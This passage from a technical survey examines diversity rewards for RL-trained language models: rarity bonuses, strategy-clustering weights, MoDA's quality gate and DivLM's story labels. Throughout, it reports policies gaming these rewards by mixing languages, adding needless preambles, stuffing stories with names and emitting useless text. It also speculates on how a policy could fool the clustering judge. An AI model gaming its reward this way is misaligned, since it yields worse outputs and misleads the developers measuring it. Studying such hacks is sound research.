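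A second version does not use the history and penalises each answer by the share of the current group that repeats it. For clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the penalties are 4/8, 1/8 and 0. If the five are correct, GRPO gives them an advantage of 0.77 and gives the wrong answers −1.29. Subtracting the penalties with a weight of 1 changes the advantages to 0.27, −1.42 and −1.29 for the three clusters, so the correct answer still becomes more likely.

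This penalty increased variety only where the policy kept failing. On unsolved problems, eight samples contained on average 5.39 different answers with the penalty and 4.81 with ordinary GRPO. On solved problems, the average was about 2.28 with either method. Both the penalty and the bonus with a constant subtracted generally beat GRPO on test problems. At the end of training, the penalty gave better results than the bonus when many attempts were allowed per problem.

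A policy can also score well under either version while lacking variety. It can maximise the history-based bonus by giving eight copies of its least-used answer, and it can avoid the penalty by giving the same set of eight different answers every time. Song and colleagues raise both cases as theoretical possibilities, but they found that in practice each version also helped somewhat with the kind of variety it doesn't target.

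### Rare solution strategies

Counting final answers can't distinguish two methods that lead to the same result. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore cluster solutions by strategy. In their example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula but show different intermediate steps belong to the same cluster, while a solution that factors the equation belongs to a different one.

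A larger model from the same family as the policy clusters all eight solutions to a problem, with instructions to ignore differences in substeps or implementation. Each solution's GRPO advantage is then multiplied by 1/f^α, where f is the number of solutions in its cluster and α is between 0 and 1. The table shows the result with α = 1 for five correct solutions that use one method, two that use another, and a wrong solution in its own cluster.

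| Cluster | GRPO advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage | Total for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct | 0.38 | 1/5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Two correct | 0.38 | 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| One wrong | −2.65 | 1 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Both correct methods get the same total, so the more common one no longer gains from having more samples. Sinha and colleagues made the same correction on their toy grid. A wrong solution always keeps a negative advantage, however rare it is. But the weights apply to wrong solutions too, so the method penalizes unusual mistakes more than common ones. A wrong solution in a cluster of five gets a fifth of the penalty that a lone one gets.

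If all eight solutions are correct, every advantage is zero, whatever the weights. So this method, the rarity reward for proofs, and the bonus for final answers all stop encouraging variety on a problem once the policy solves it every time. Darling's product reward doesn't have this limit, because correct solutions in clusters of different sizes earn different rewards.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test. AUC@K is roughly the average of pass@k for k from 1 to K.

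| Model | AIME, AUC@64 | AIME, AUC@256 | HLE, AUC@64 | HLE, AUC@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.112 | 0.291 |
| GRPO | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.112 | 0.273 |
| Strategy weights | 0.160 | 0.335 | 0.138 | 0.291 |

Hu and colleagues write that their method scored highest in every comparison, but it only tied with the untrained model on HLE at 256 attempts. With Qwen3 8B, it also outscored two other methods for preventing collapse, but it beat the better one by only 0.003 to 0.012.

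### Keeping the bonus below the main reward

If developers add a rarity bonus to the correctness reward, they need to limit the bonus so that a rare wrong solution doesn't score higher than a correct one. If a correct solution earns 1 plus the rarity reward from the first example, a solution from the correct cluster of five earns 1.47, while a lone wrong solution earns 2.08 from rarity alone. With 128 samples, the bonus for a lone solution would be 4.85. A bonus based on the probability of the whole text has no practical upper limit, since each extra token makes the text less probable.

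If the bonus can never exceed the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, no wrong solution can earn more than a right one. Multiplying by correctness has the same effect, and the reward for rare proofs does this. It also keeps the reward for every correct proof above 0.75, so a policy can't gain much from rarity alone.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, which also caps its diversity reward, uses another safeguard called *potential-based shaping*. This assigns a number Φ(s) to each partial solution s and, in its simplest form, adds Φ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward at every step. Over a whole solution, these bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ has the same value at the end of every solution, the total bonus is the same for all of them, so it can't change which policy is best.

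This guarantee limits how much the bonus can encourage diversity. If two methods are equally correct, a policy that always uses one is as good as a policy that uses both, and a bonus that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can't make the varied policy score higher. The bonus can only influence what the policy tries during training. If Φ still depends on diversity at the end of a solution, the bonus can reward variety, but the guarantee no longer holds.

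### What a correctness check leaves open

Even with a correctness check, a policy can game a diversity reward by making correct solutions look unusual. Li and colleagues' policy added chatty remarks to its solutions, and the policy trained with DQO added whole new problems. None of the three studies of rarity rewards reports similar gaming, but two of the rewards could be gamed this way.

Lean accepts a proof with a renamed variable, an unnecessary step or an added comment. Each of these can make the proof less probable and so raise its reward, from 0.76 to at most 1. He, Fried and Welleck found that their reward increased the number of unique proofs, but proofs that differ only in a variable name may count as unique. They cut proofs off at 512 tokens, which limits how much padding a policy can add.

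A policy could exploit strategy weights by getting the judge to classify a familiar solution as a new method, for instance by describing a geometric interpretation before solving the problem by algebra as usual. With α = 1, moving a correct solution from a cluster of five to a cluster of its own multiplies its advantage by five. The instructions to ignore superficial differences are a precaution, since Hu and colleagues argue that other measures reward such differences but don't show a policy exploiting them. The bonus for rare final answers depends only on the answer, so cosmetic changes don't affect it.

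Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that are right by luck. Faulty reasoning that reaches the correct number probably differs from the other solutions, so a judge may put it in its own cluster, where it gets the largest weight. Rewarding rare strategies could therefore reinforce bad reasoning more than ordinary GRPO does. Lean proofs don't have this problem because Lean checks every step.

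### Whether higher pass@k means new strategies

Guessing can raise pass@k on AIME, though less than on multiple-choice questions. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that picked one at random each time would have a pass@256 of 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. A policy that chooses among a few plausible answers would do much better. The penalty for repeated final answers encourages a policy to spread its answers in this way, so some of the penalty's benefit at large k may come from lucky guesses. The gains on Lean proofs are better evidence, since a random guess will almost never pass the proof checker.

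Even a real improvement may come from strategies that the model already had. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem with a particular method once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 200. Pass@128 then rises from 1% to 47%, although the method isn't new. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with EMPO and GRPO to the untrained model, both policies' advantage shrank as k grew, and the untrained model sometimes overtook them. They conclude that training mainly helped the policies find solutions that the untrained model could already produce.

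On HLE, strategy weights brought AUC@256 back to the untrained model's level after GRPO had lowered it. The weights seem to have kept the model from concentrating on a few methods more than they helped it discover new ones. On AIME, the method beat the untrained model, 0.335 to 0.302, but the gain could come from better use of existing strategies or from wider guessing.

Hu and colleagues also directly examined the strategies the models used. For 20 AIME problems, they collected the methods in human-written solutions and checked by hand which ones appeared among each model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained and untrained models covered the same share of methods on 16 problems, and the trained model covered more on the other four. On one geometry problem, the trained model used all five human methods, while the untrained model used two.

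This is the most direct evidence that rewarding rare strategies can broaden the methods a policy uses, but it comes from only four problems. The trained model may also have covered more methods partly because it solved the problems more often, since wrong solutions didn't count. Hu and colleagues didn't compare it with a policy trained by ordinary GRPO. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for a similar reward and found that it led to fewer approaches than GRPO, but nobody has repeated Lee and colleagues' independent count on Hu and colleagues' models.

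## MoDA: paying for difference only above a quality threshold

For open-ended requests, developers have to rely on a quality score to withhold diversity rewards from bad answers. MoDA (Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment) sets a threshold for each prompt and rewards an answer's diversity only if its quality score reaches that threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduced the method, and its developers published a longer evaluation in September 2026, with Qwen3-8B as the main model.

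### One policy in six roles

During training, the policy answers each prompt six times, each time with a different role number in its instructions, such as "You are Role 1." The numbers have no meaning at the start, and one network plays all six roles.

Role numbers let the policy coordinate its answers, which DQO can't do because it samples them independently. Six independent draws from six equally likely answers include every answer only 1.5% of the time, but a policy that learns a different answer for each role produces all six every time.

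### The reward

A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gives each answer a quality score q. The total reward for answer yᵢ is

reward = μ · tanh((q − T)/σ) + 100 · G · min over j ≠ i of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) − penalties

The first term rewards quality. T is the threshold and σ sets how quickly the term changes around it. The tanh function keeps the result between −μ and μ, so a very high score can't dominate the total. The developers' settings include a "thresholding base reward" of 0.5, which is probably μ.

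The second term rewards diversity. The quality gate G is 1 if q is at least T and 0 otherwise. d is the distance between the embeddings of two answers, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest of the other five.

The penalties apply to answers that are too long, are in the wrong language, have formatting faults, or contain leaked role labels. Training uses standard GRPO, including division by the group's standard deviation, with a KL penalty.

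If μ is 0.5, the quality term can differ by at most 1 between two answers, and an extra distance of 0.01 offsets that. Higher quality above the threshold therefore adds almost nothing to the reward, so the gate provides nearly all the protection for quality.

### Setting the threshold

Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times and the reward model scores the answers. If s_min, s_max and s̄ are the lowest, highest and average scores,

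T = s_min + α · (s_max − s̄)

σ = γ · (s̄ − s_min)

where α and γ are constants, and a tiny number added to the second formula prevents division by zero.

Suppose the five scores for "Give one idea for a rainy afternoon" are 4, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and both constants are 1. The average is 8, so T = 4 + (10 − 8) = 6 and σ = 8 − 4 = 4. The table shows the rewards, without penalties, for six answers with invented scores and distances.

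| Role and answer | Score | Distance to nearest | Quality reward | Diversity reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Bake some fresh bread | 9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 10 | −0.86 |
| 2: Make a homemade loaf | 8 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 | −0.86 |
| 3: Play a board game | 8 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 60 | 0.87 |
| 4: Draw your street from memory | 7 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 70 | 1.21 |
| 5: Phone an old friend | 8 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 60 | 0.87 |
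| 6: Gravel sing of Tuesday | 1 | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −1.23 |

The random string is the farthest from the other answers, but it fails the gate and gets no reward for that distance. Without the gate, its total would be 89.6, the highest in the group, because the quality term alone would barely offset the reward for distance.

The bread answer has the highest quality score, but training makes it less likely in role 1 because role 2 gave almost the same answer. The answer with the highest advantage has the lowest quality score of those that passed the threshold.

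The gate doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model. Adding 10 to every score raises T by 10, and doubling every score doubles T, so the same answers pass. By contrast, the ranking under Darling's product reward changes with the zero point of the quality scale.

However, one unlucky sample can change the threshold a lot. With α = 1, reference scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7 give a threshold of 6.8. If one of the sixes had been a 0, the threshold would be 2, and answers far below the model's usual standard would earn the full diversity reward. Because the developers compute the thresholds once, the error would last throughout training.

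The rule is strictest where the original model has collapsed completely. If the model gives the same answer five times, all five scores are equal and T is that score. A new answer then has to score at least as well as the repeated one to earn any diversity reward. If the reward model is also biased towards familiar text, it may score good answers below T because they are unusual.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics used similar gates long before language models. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method that gives a robot controller its novelty score if its performance reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. That threshold starts low and can only rise as the population improves. MoDA's threshold is set using the original model and stays fixed, so it gets easier to reach as the policy improves.

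*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* also uses a gate, but with a single threshold for the whole task, chosen on validation data. That can work when all prompts ask for the same kind of text. MoDA trains on 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended requests, whose typical scores may differ widely. With both gates, a tiny difference in score can decide whether an answer earns its whole diversity reward or none of it. *Creative Priming* avoids this with a sigmoid, which raises the reward gradually around the threshold.

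### Distance to the nearest answer

If MoDA used the average distance to the other answers, one outlier could raise the diversity reward for all the others. Suppose five roles suggest baking bread in identical words and the sixth gives a random string at a distance of 0.9. Each bread answer is then at an average distance of 0.9/5 = 0.18 from the others and passes the quality gate, so it would earn 18 points for diversity. With the distance to the nearest answer, each bread answer earns 0 because it has an identical copy.

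Adding an answer to a group can't increase the distance between another answer and its nearest neighbour, so an outlier can never raise another answer's diversity reward. If the outlier is a bad answer, the gate also stops it from earning a reward itself.

The drawback is that the nearest distance gives no partial credit. If the six roles produce three ideas, each twice, every answer earns 0, the same as if all six were identical. DQO's volume reward would distinguish these groups. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) averages the distance to several nearest neighbours, which penalizes a single duplicate less but again lets a more distant answer raise the score.

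### Training without the gate

The developers trained Qwen3-8B with several simpler rewards. In the table, accuracy is the average over seven tests of general capability, with and without a role number in the instructions. Diversity, which the developers call SBERT diversity, is the average embedding distance between answers generated with role numbers. The answers are to 100 held-out prompts from Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests.

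| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | SBERT diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity, no gate | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity, no gate | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity, no gate | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
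| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The ungated run with a weight of 100 uses the same diversity weight as MoDA, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the gate. The ungated run scored almost four times as high as MoDA on diversity, but its accuracy with roles was only 5.4%. One of the seven tests has yes-or-no questions, and three others have four options per question. Guessing on these four tests and getting every question wrong on the other three would give an average of about 18%, so the policy can't have been giving usable answers most of the time.

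In this observed case of gaming, the policy earned a near-perfect diversity score with answers that were mostly useless. The accuracy figures don't show whether those answers were random text, off-topic replies or something else.

*Beyond pass@k* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. When Qwen3-4B was trained only to write programs that differ from each other, as measured by the plagiarism detector JPlag, its programs became more diverse but stopped working.

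An ungated reward can still work with a suitable weight. With a weight of 1, both diversity and accuracy rose above the original model's. The developers tested no weight between 1 and 10, and one in that range might match MoDA. The gate's practical advantage is that developers don't have to find such a weight. As another precaution, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* gradually lowers the weight of the diversity reward during training.

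### Foreign words, preambles and role labels

*Forty Shades of Blue* credits the gate with preventing language switching, verbosity and irrelevant answers. The later evaluation shows that the gate wasn't enough to prevent language switching or verbosity.

The developers report that without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the policy learned to increase its reward by mixing languages. They give no scores for these runs. GLM-4-9B, another model they trained, mixed languages so badly that they increased its penalty weight from 0.1. The new weight is 100 in the text but 10 in the table of settings.

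Switching languages probably raises the reward because of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that measures distance in training. Its repository page, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, labels it as an English model, so it may place a translation far from the original even though both mean the same thing. The gate prevents this only if the reward model gives the translation a lower score. The penalty may also be too small to prevent it. If the raw penalty is at most 1, then at a weight of 0.1 it lowers the reward by no more than an extra distance of 0.001 raises it.

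The policy that Li and colleagues rewarded for new word sequences also switched languages, but diversity rewards aren't the only cause of language mixing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found non-English tokens in stories from a model trained only on a quality signal, so some of the mixing in MoDA may come from errors in the reward model.

A policy can also evade a language penalty. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, which rewards a model for reasoning in the user's language. The policy kept using Chinese and English words and added just enough of the required language to pass a coarse detector. A policy could evade MoDA's penalty in the same way if MoDA's detector were equally coarse.

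Verbosity remained a problem even with the length penalty. The reward model tends to score long answers higher, and the penalty applies only above 512 tokens, so adding a short preamble to an answer below that limit incurs no penalty. GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model..." Removing them raised its NoveltyBench utility from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the untrained model's 4.14. The developers attribute this gaming to the quality score, but the preambles could also affect the measured distance. The embedding model cuts off its input after 256 word pieces by default, according to a copy of its description, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*. Unless the developers changed this, the distance reflects the preamble but not the end of a long answer.

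The penalty for role labels seems to be a precaution. The developers don't report a policy that earned rewards by leaking its role number, but if each answer began with its number, the answers would differ slightly even when they contained the same idea. In one ablation, the developers told the policy to begin its answers with words such as "APPLE" or "BANANA", and for the same reason they removed these words before measuring diversity. The ablations don't remove the penalties one at a time, so they can't show how much each one contributed.

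### Results on open-ended prompts

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA policy gave 40 distinct shades, more than the original model did. The policy can't simply have learned one fixed answer for each of its six roles, because that would have produced at most six shades.

The main evaluation sampled ten answers to each prompt in four collections. These were Infinite-Chat, NoveltyBench, HypoBench, where the model proposes hypotheses that explain a dataset, and PreScience, where it proposes a likely follow-up to earlier research. The next table gives the results with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. The classifier score comes from a small network that predicts whether two answers differ in content.

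| Model | Infinite-Chat, SBERT | Infinite-Chat, classifier | All four, SBERT | All four, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.427 |
| Darling, same prompts as MoDA | 0.203 | 0.430 | 0.312 | 0.477 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.410 | 0.271 | 0.453 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.472 | 0.419 | 0.482 |

MoDA's developers highlight its 265% increase in SBERT diversity over the original model on Infinite-Chat. Across all four collections, the increase was 155%. DivPO, another method, trains on pairs that favour rare good answers. MoDA's SBERT diversity was 76% higher than DivPO's on Infinite-Chat and 55% higher overall, but DivPO was more diverse on PreScience (0.233 compared with 0.176).

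SBERT diversity is close to the quantity MoDA was trained to increase, since both are based on distances between sentence embeddings. The paper refers to an appendix for the evaluation's embedding model, but the appendix names only the one used for the classifier, so the evaluation may use the same MiniLM model as the reward.

The classifier is a more independent check because it uses a different embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and was trained on labels from a third model. By its scores, MoDA improved on the original model by 18% on Infinite-Chat and 13% overall, and its overall lead over Darling was tiny. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the classifier's scores are much weaker evidence of a large increase in distinct ideas.

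The printed examples show some problems that the scores don't measure. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named six different books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The policy seems to have varied the title around the word "night". When asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, two roles gave almost identical texts, and another suggested a move for White, although it was Black's turn.

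### Quality of the varied answers

For Infinite-Chat, the developers measured quality by accuracy on the seven capability tests, not by judging the answers themselves. They ran the policy with role numbers to measure diversity but without them on the capability tests. Their claim that MoDA beats every baseline on both quality and diversity for Infinite-Chat therefore combines results from two different modes.

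Each of the other three collections has its own quality score, and the results are mixed. With reasoning off, NoveltyBench utility rose from 4.58 to 5.47, but quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80 on HypoBench and from 4.25 to 3.96 on PreScience.

The trade-off was much worse with reasoning switched on. SBERT diversity on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, so two answers to the same prompt had almost nothing in common by this measure. The ungated policies, whose answers were useless, scored only slightly higher. On NoveltyBench, diversity rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while utility fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Utility normally rises when a model gives more distinct answers, so the individual answers must have become considerably worse. The gate may have been too lenient in this setting, or the policy may have learned to produce poor answers that the training reward model overrated.

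### General capability

The developers report that MoDA raised average accuracy on the seven tests from the original model's 62.9% to 73.2%, a gain of 10.3 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. DivPO's average was 66.2%, 7.0 points lower than MoDA's.

Two tests account for about five sixths of the gain. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On the other five tests, changes ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 10.6-point gain. DivPO and Darling also scored much higher than the original model on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

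The results for Llama 3.1 8B make this more plausible. Before training, it scored 16% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. With Qwen3's reasoning mode on, the average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8% after MoDA training, which could be chance, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

*Forty Shades of Blue* had reported relative gains of 29.1% in SBERT diversity and 22.4% in general capability. It used five capability tests instead of seven, so the capability figures in particular aren't comparable.

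### How much the role numbers matter

Adding role numbers to the untrained model's instructions raised its SBERT diversity on Infinite-Chat only from 0.132 to 0.145, so most of MoDA's gain comes from training.

Whether the policy needs six roles is less clear. One ablation used "You are Role 1." for every answer and reached a diversity of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for MoDA in the same table. Six handwritten personas, such as a patient educator and a sceptical analyst, reached only 0.194. The coordination that motivated the roles seems to have contributed little in these runs.

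These runs were shorter, which also affects the comparison with DivPO. The ablation models trained for two passes over the data, while MoDA and DivPO trained for four in the main evaluation. This may explain why MoDA's diversity is 0.482 in the main results but only 0.257 in the ablation table, slightly below DivPO's 0.274. The shorter training doesn't explain why MoDA's accuracy is the same in both tables, at 73.2%. More training may make the roles more distinct, but the developers don't report a full-length single-role run.

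All of MoDA's diversity scores come from answers generated with role numbers, so they don't show how varied the policy's answers are without role numbers. The ungated runs suggest that much of the learned behaviour depends on the role number. At a diversity weight of 100, their accuracy was 5.4% with role numbers and 61.6% without them, close to the original model's 62.9%. If MoDA's variety depends on role numbers in the same way, a developer would have to add a role number, perhaps chosen at random, to every request that calls for a varied answer.

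## Rewards for varied genre, style and names in short stories

MoDA measures the difference between two answers as a single embedding distance, so its reward doesn't depend on what kind of difference it is. For stories, developers can instead list the features they want to vary. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, published by Zahra Solati Dehkordi and Vasileios Lampos in October 2026, does this with a method called DivLM. A second language model acts as a judge, labeling each story's genre, style and tone and listing its named entities, such as characters. The policy gets a higher reward when the ten stories it writes for a prompt are spread evenly over the labels and share few names.

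Stories from current models could be much more varied. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using requests as plain as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Training data alone doesn't explain this repetition, since only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of the eleven words that mark the pattern.

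### An even spread over labels

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos don't use word-based or embedding measures as rewards, because they consider such measures possible to game and too crude to capture style and narrative. They use embedding distance only for evaluation. They don't report a policy that gamed such a measure, so their choice of reward is a precaution against gaming.

The judge, Gemma 3 12B, chooses among nine genres, derived from 10,634 books on Goodreads by merging genres that often overlap. There are three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy) and three tones (humorous, somber and neutral).

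If G stories fall into K categories, the most even split puts either c_L or c_H stories in each, where c_L is G/K rounded down and c_H is G/K rounded up. For ten stories and three tones, these numbers are 3 and 4. A story whose category contains n stories scores

category score = 1 − min(|n − c_L|, |n − c_H|) / (G − c_H)

Suppose eight stories are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral. The number of somber stories is four away from the nearest target, so each somber story scores 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. The numbers of humorous and neutral stories are each two away, so those stories score 1 − 2/6 = 2/3. Training therefore favours the rare tones.

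The formula needs a correction when too many categories reach the higher target. A perfect split has only one category of four, but in a 4/4/2 split, the eight stories in the larger categories would each score 1 and the two in the smallest would each score only 5/6. DivLM subtracts 1/3 from each of the eight scores, lowering them to 2/3, so the rarer tone again scores higher.

The correction doesn't fix every such case, because the score also penalises a category for having too few stories. When ten stories split 5/4/1 across three tones, the stories in each tone score 5/6, 1 and 2/3 respectively. The lone story gets the lowest score, so training makes its tone even rarer. By contrast, the weights for rare solution strategies always favour the rarer option, because they divide by cluster size. Genre is less affected because, with nine genres and ten stories, the lower target is 1, so a lone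 story gets the full score.

Like Darling, the method also needs some variety to start with, because ten stories with the same tone all score 0.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained a policy with each of three versions of the category score, then compared the policies by the sum of their genre, style and tone scores, which has a maximum of 3. The policy trained with the corrected formula scored 1.92, and the one trained with the uncorrected formula scored 1.71. A third version, which aimed for exactly G/K stories per category even when this isn't a whole number, led to a score of 1.63. The 1.92 matches the main results, which use the corrected formula. If all three policies were scored with that formula, the policy trained on it had an advantage.

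### Names, and how the policy inflated them

Names have no fixed list of categories, so DivLM checks how many of the other stories in the group share each one. If story i contains the set of entities Q, and entity v appears in g(v) of the G stories,

entity score = (1 − (1/|Q|) · Σ over v in Q of (g(v) − 1)/(G − 1))^h

Entities that already appear in the prompt don't count. The exponent h sets how harshly the score treats repetition.

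With h = 1, a story whose four names appear in every other story scores 1 − 4/4 = 0. If the policy adds twelve names that no other story uses, the score rises to 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, although the four repeated names remain. To prevent this, DivLM caps both |Q| and the sum at the number of entities the original model typically uses. With a cap of four, the story with sixteen names also scores 1 − 4/4 = 0.

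The policy did exploit the uncapped formula. The table gives the average number of entities per group of ten stories, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and for policies trained with four versions of the score.

| Entity score | Unique entities | Repeated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28 | 4.7 |
| No cap | 62 | 2.8 |
| Penalty for an unusual number of entities | 49 | 2.4 |
| Exponential of the negative sum, without dividing by the number of entities | 21 | 2.1 |
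| Cap | 26 | 1.5 |

Without the cap, the policy gamed the reward by more than doubling the number of unique names, though the counts don't show whether the extra names made the stories worse. Repetition also fell, so part of the reward came from the intended improvement. The exponential version removes the incentive to add names, since a unique name leaves its sum unchanged, but the policy can still raise its score by leaving out shared names. Only the capped version kept the number of names near the original while cutting repetition by two thirds.

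The cap still allows some stuffing. If the cap is four, a story with one shared name can add three unique ones and go from 0 to 0.75. A higher exponent reduces this gain. DivLM uses h = 5, which turns 0.75 into 0.24. With h = 1, the pressure was too weak and repetition eventually increased during training.

A story without names gets the average score of the stories that have them, which is meant to be neutral. But removing all the names from a story with a below-average score would raise its score.

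The entity score compares only the ten stories written for one prompt, so a policy could use the same ten names for every prompt and still score 1. It also doesn't measure whether names are plausible. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that forbidding a list of overused names led to repetition of other names and more than halved the share of names that occur in civil registries. DivLM's reward could have similar effects.

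### A minimum standard for every story

DivLM's quality score is the fraction of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, reaches an ending, and contains no comments about itself, such as "Here is your story". Malformed stories get −1 instead. A story is malformed if it has fewer than 50 words, if fewer than 30% of its tokens are distinct, if it contains stray formatting code, or if the judge finds it incoherent or ungrammatical.

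The diversity score is the average of the genre, style, tone and entity scores. DivLM adds it to the quality score only if the quality score reaches a threshold. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried thresholds of 2/3 and 1, and chose 2/3. The examples below are invented.

| Story | Quality score | Diversity score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Unusual, ignores the prompt and has no ending | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
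| Unusual, has no ending | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.57 |
| Familiar, passes every check | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| Unusual, passes every check | 1 | 0.9 | 1.90 |

The fixed penalty gives nonsense the lowest reward in any group, however unusual it is. But a story that fails one check can still outscore one that passes them all if its diversity score is more than 1/3 higher. At least 98% of the trained Llama model's stories passed each check, so this didn't become common. The penalty and the threshold are precautions, and the paper describes no run in which a policy earned its reward with malformed text.

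Training tended to make stories shorter. The original model wrote 481 words on average, while the trained model wrote 366 with the weakest length penalty tested. A stronger penalty brought the average back to 484. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added the penalty to keep comparisons fair and don't describe the shortening as gaming. However, shorter stories have less room for shared names, and *Diverse, not Short* reports that even some reward models favour short texts.

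### Results

DivLM first trains the base model on passages from 150 novels and story collections, about 18 million tokens in total. The resulting model no longer follows instructions well, so DivLM adds back 60% of the difference between the instruction-tuned model's weights and the base model's. It then trains the model using GRPO with the reward described above, on 3,000 prompts from a Reddit writing forum.

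The table shows results for 100 test prompts, with ten stories per prompt. Quality is the average pass rate on the three checks and a coherence test. Genres is the average number of different genres in ten stories, calculated from the published coverage. Embedding distance here is half the cosine distance used earlier.

| Model | Quality | Complete stories | Genres | Diversity score | Embedding distance |
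|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.92 | 73% | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| After training on books | 0.74 | 11% | 2.4 | 0.57 | 0.174 |
| DQO | 0.98 | 98% | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 2% | 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 99% | 3.4 | 0.71 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.90 | 63% | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.124 |
| DivLM (Gemma) | 0.99 | 98% | 2.8 | 0.61 | 0.179 |

DivLM nearly doubled Llama's diversity score and raised Gemma's by 42%. Gemma's gain may be smaller partly because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tuned the settings only for Llama. They repeated the Llama evaluation five times and got very similar results, so sampling noise is small, but they didn't repeat the training, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

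The diversity score favours DivLM because DivLM was trained on it. Embedding distance is a more independent measure. For Llama at a temperature of 0.8, DivLM raised it by 81% to 0.215, about three quarters of the distance between human stories for the same prompts (0.297). The original model reached only 0.138 even at a temperature of 1.2.

DDPO, which gives more weight to preference pairs with an unusual winner, had the highest embedding distance, but hardly any of its stories had an ending. One likely reason is the 700-token limit, which cuts off longer stories. DivLM's reward penalised unfinished stories directly, whereas DDPO learned from human stories of any length, so the quality comparison isn't quite fair. DQO, which rewards the volume of a group's embeddings, kept its quality but added almost no diversity.

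Three human raters also found DivLM's stories more varied. They scored sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts from 1 to 5. DivLM and DQO scored almost the same for quality (4.02 and 4.01), but DivLM scored 3.87 for diversity and DQO scored 2.82. DDPO scored 2.95 for diversity and only 1.79 for quality.

### How much the reward contributed

More than half of the increase in Llama's diversity score came from training on the books, before reinforcement learning began. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos skipped this step and applied the same reward directly to the instruction-tuned model, the score rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, and the number of tones didn't change. They suggest that training on the books widened the range of stories the policy could try, which gave GRPO more to reinforce.

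The results also depended on how much of the instruction tuning they restored. With 40% or less, the policy either never reached the quality threshold or didn't stay above it, so it got little training in diversity. With all of it restored, the policy wrote good stories but had little freedom to vary them.

Another ablation kept the books but rewarded embedding distance instead of the labels. The trained policy's embedding distance was 0.230, barely above DivLM's 0.226, but its diversity score fell to 0.49 from a starting score of 0.57. Its styles were less varied than the original model's, and only 85% of its stories were complete. A policy can therefore increase the embedding distance between its stories while making their styles less varied. This supports the decision to reward labels, although the labels measure exactly what DivLM was trained to vary. Human ratings could have shown which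 policy's stories differed more, but the raters saw neither ablation.

### Whether the labels can be trusted

On 100 stories, the judge agreed with human labels 89.86% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.63% of the time. Both figures are averages over four quality checks and the three kinds of label.

| Label | Between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
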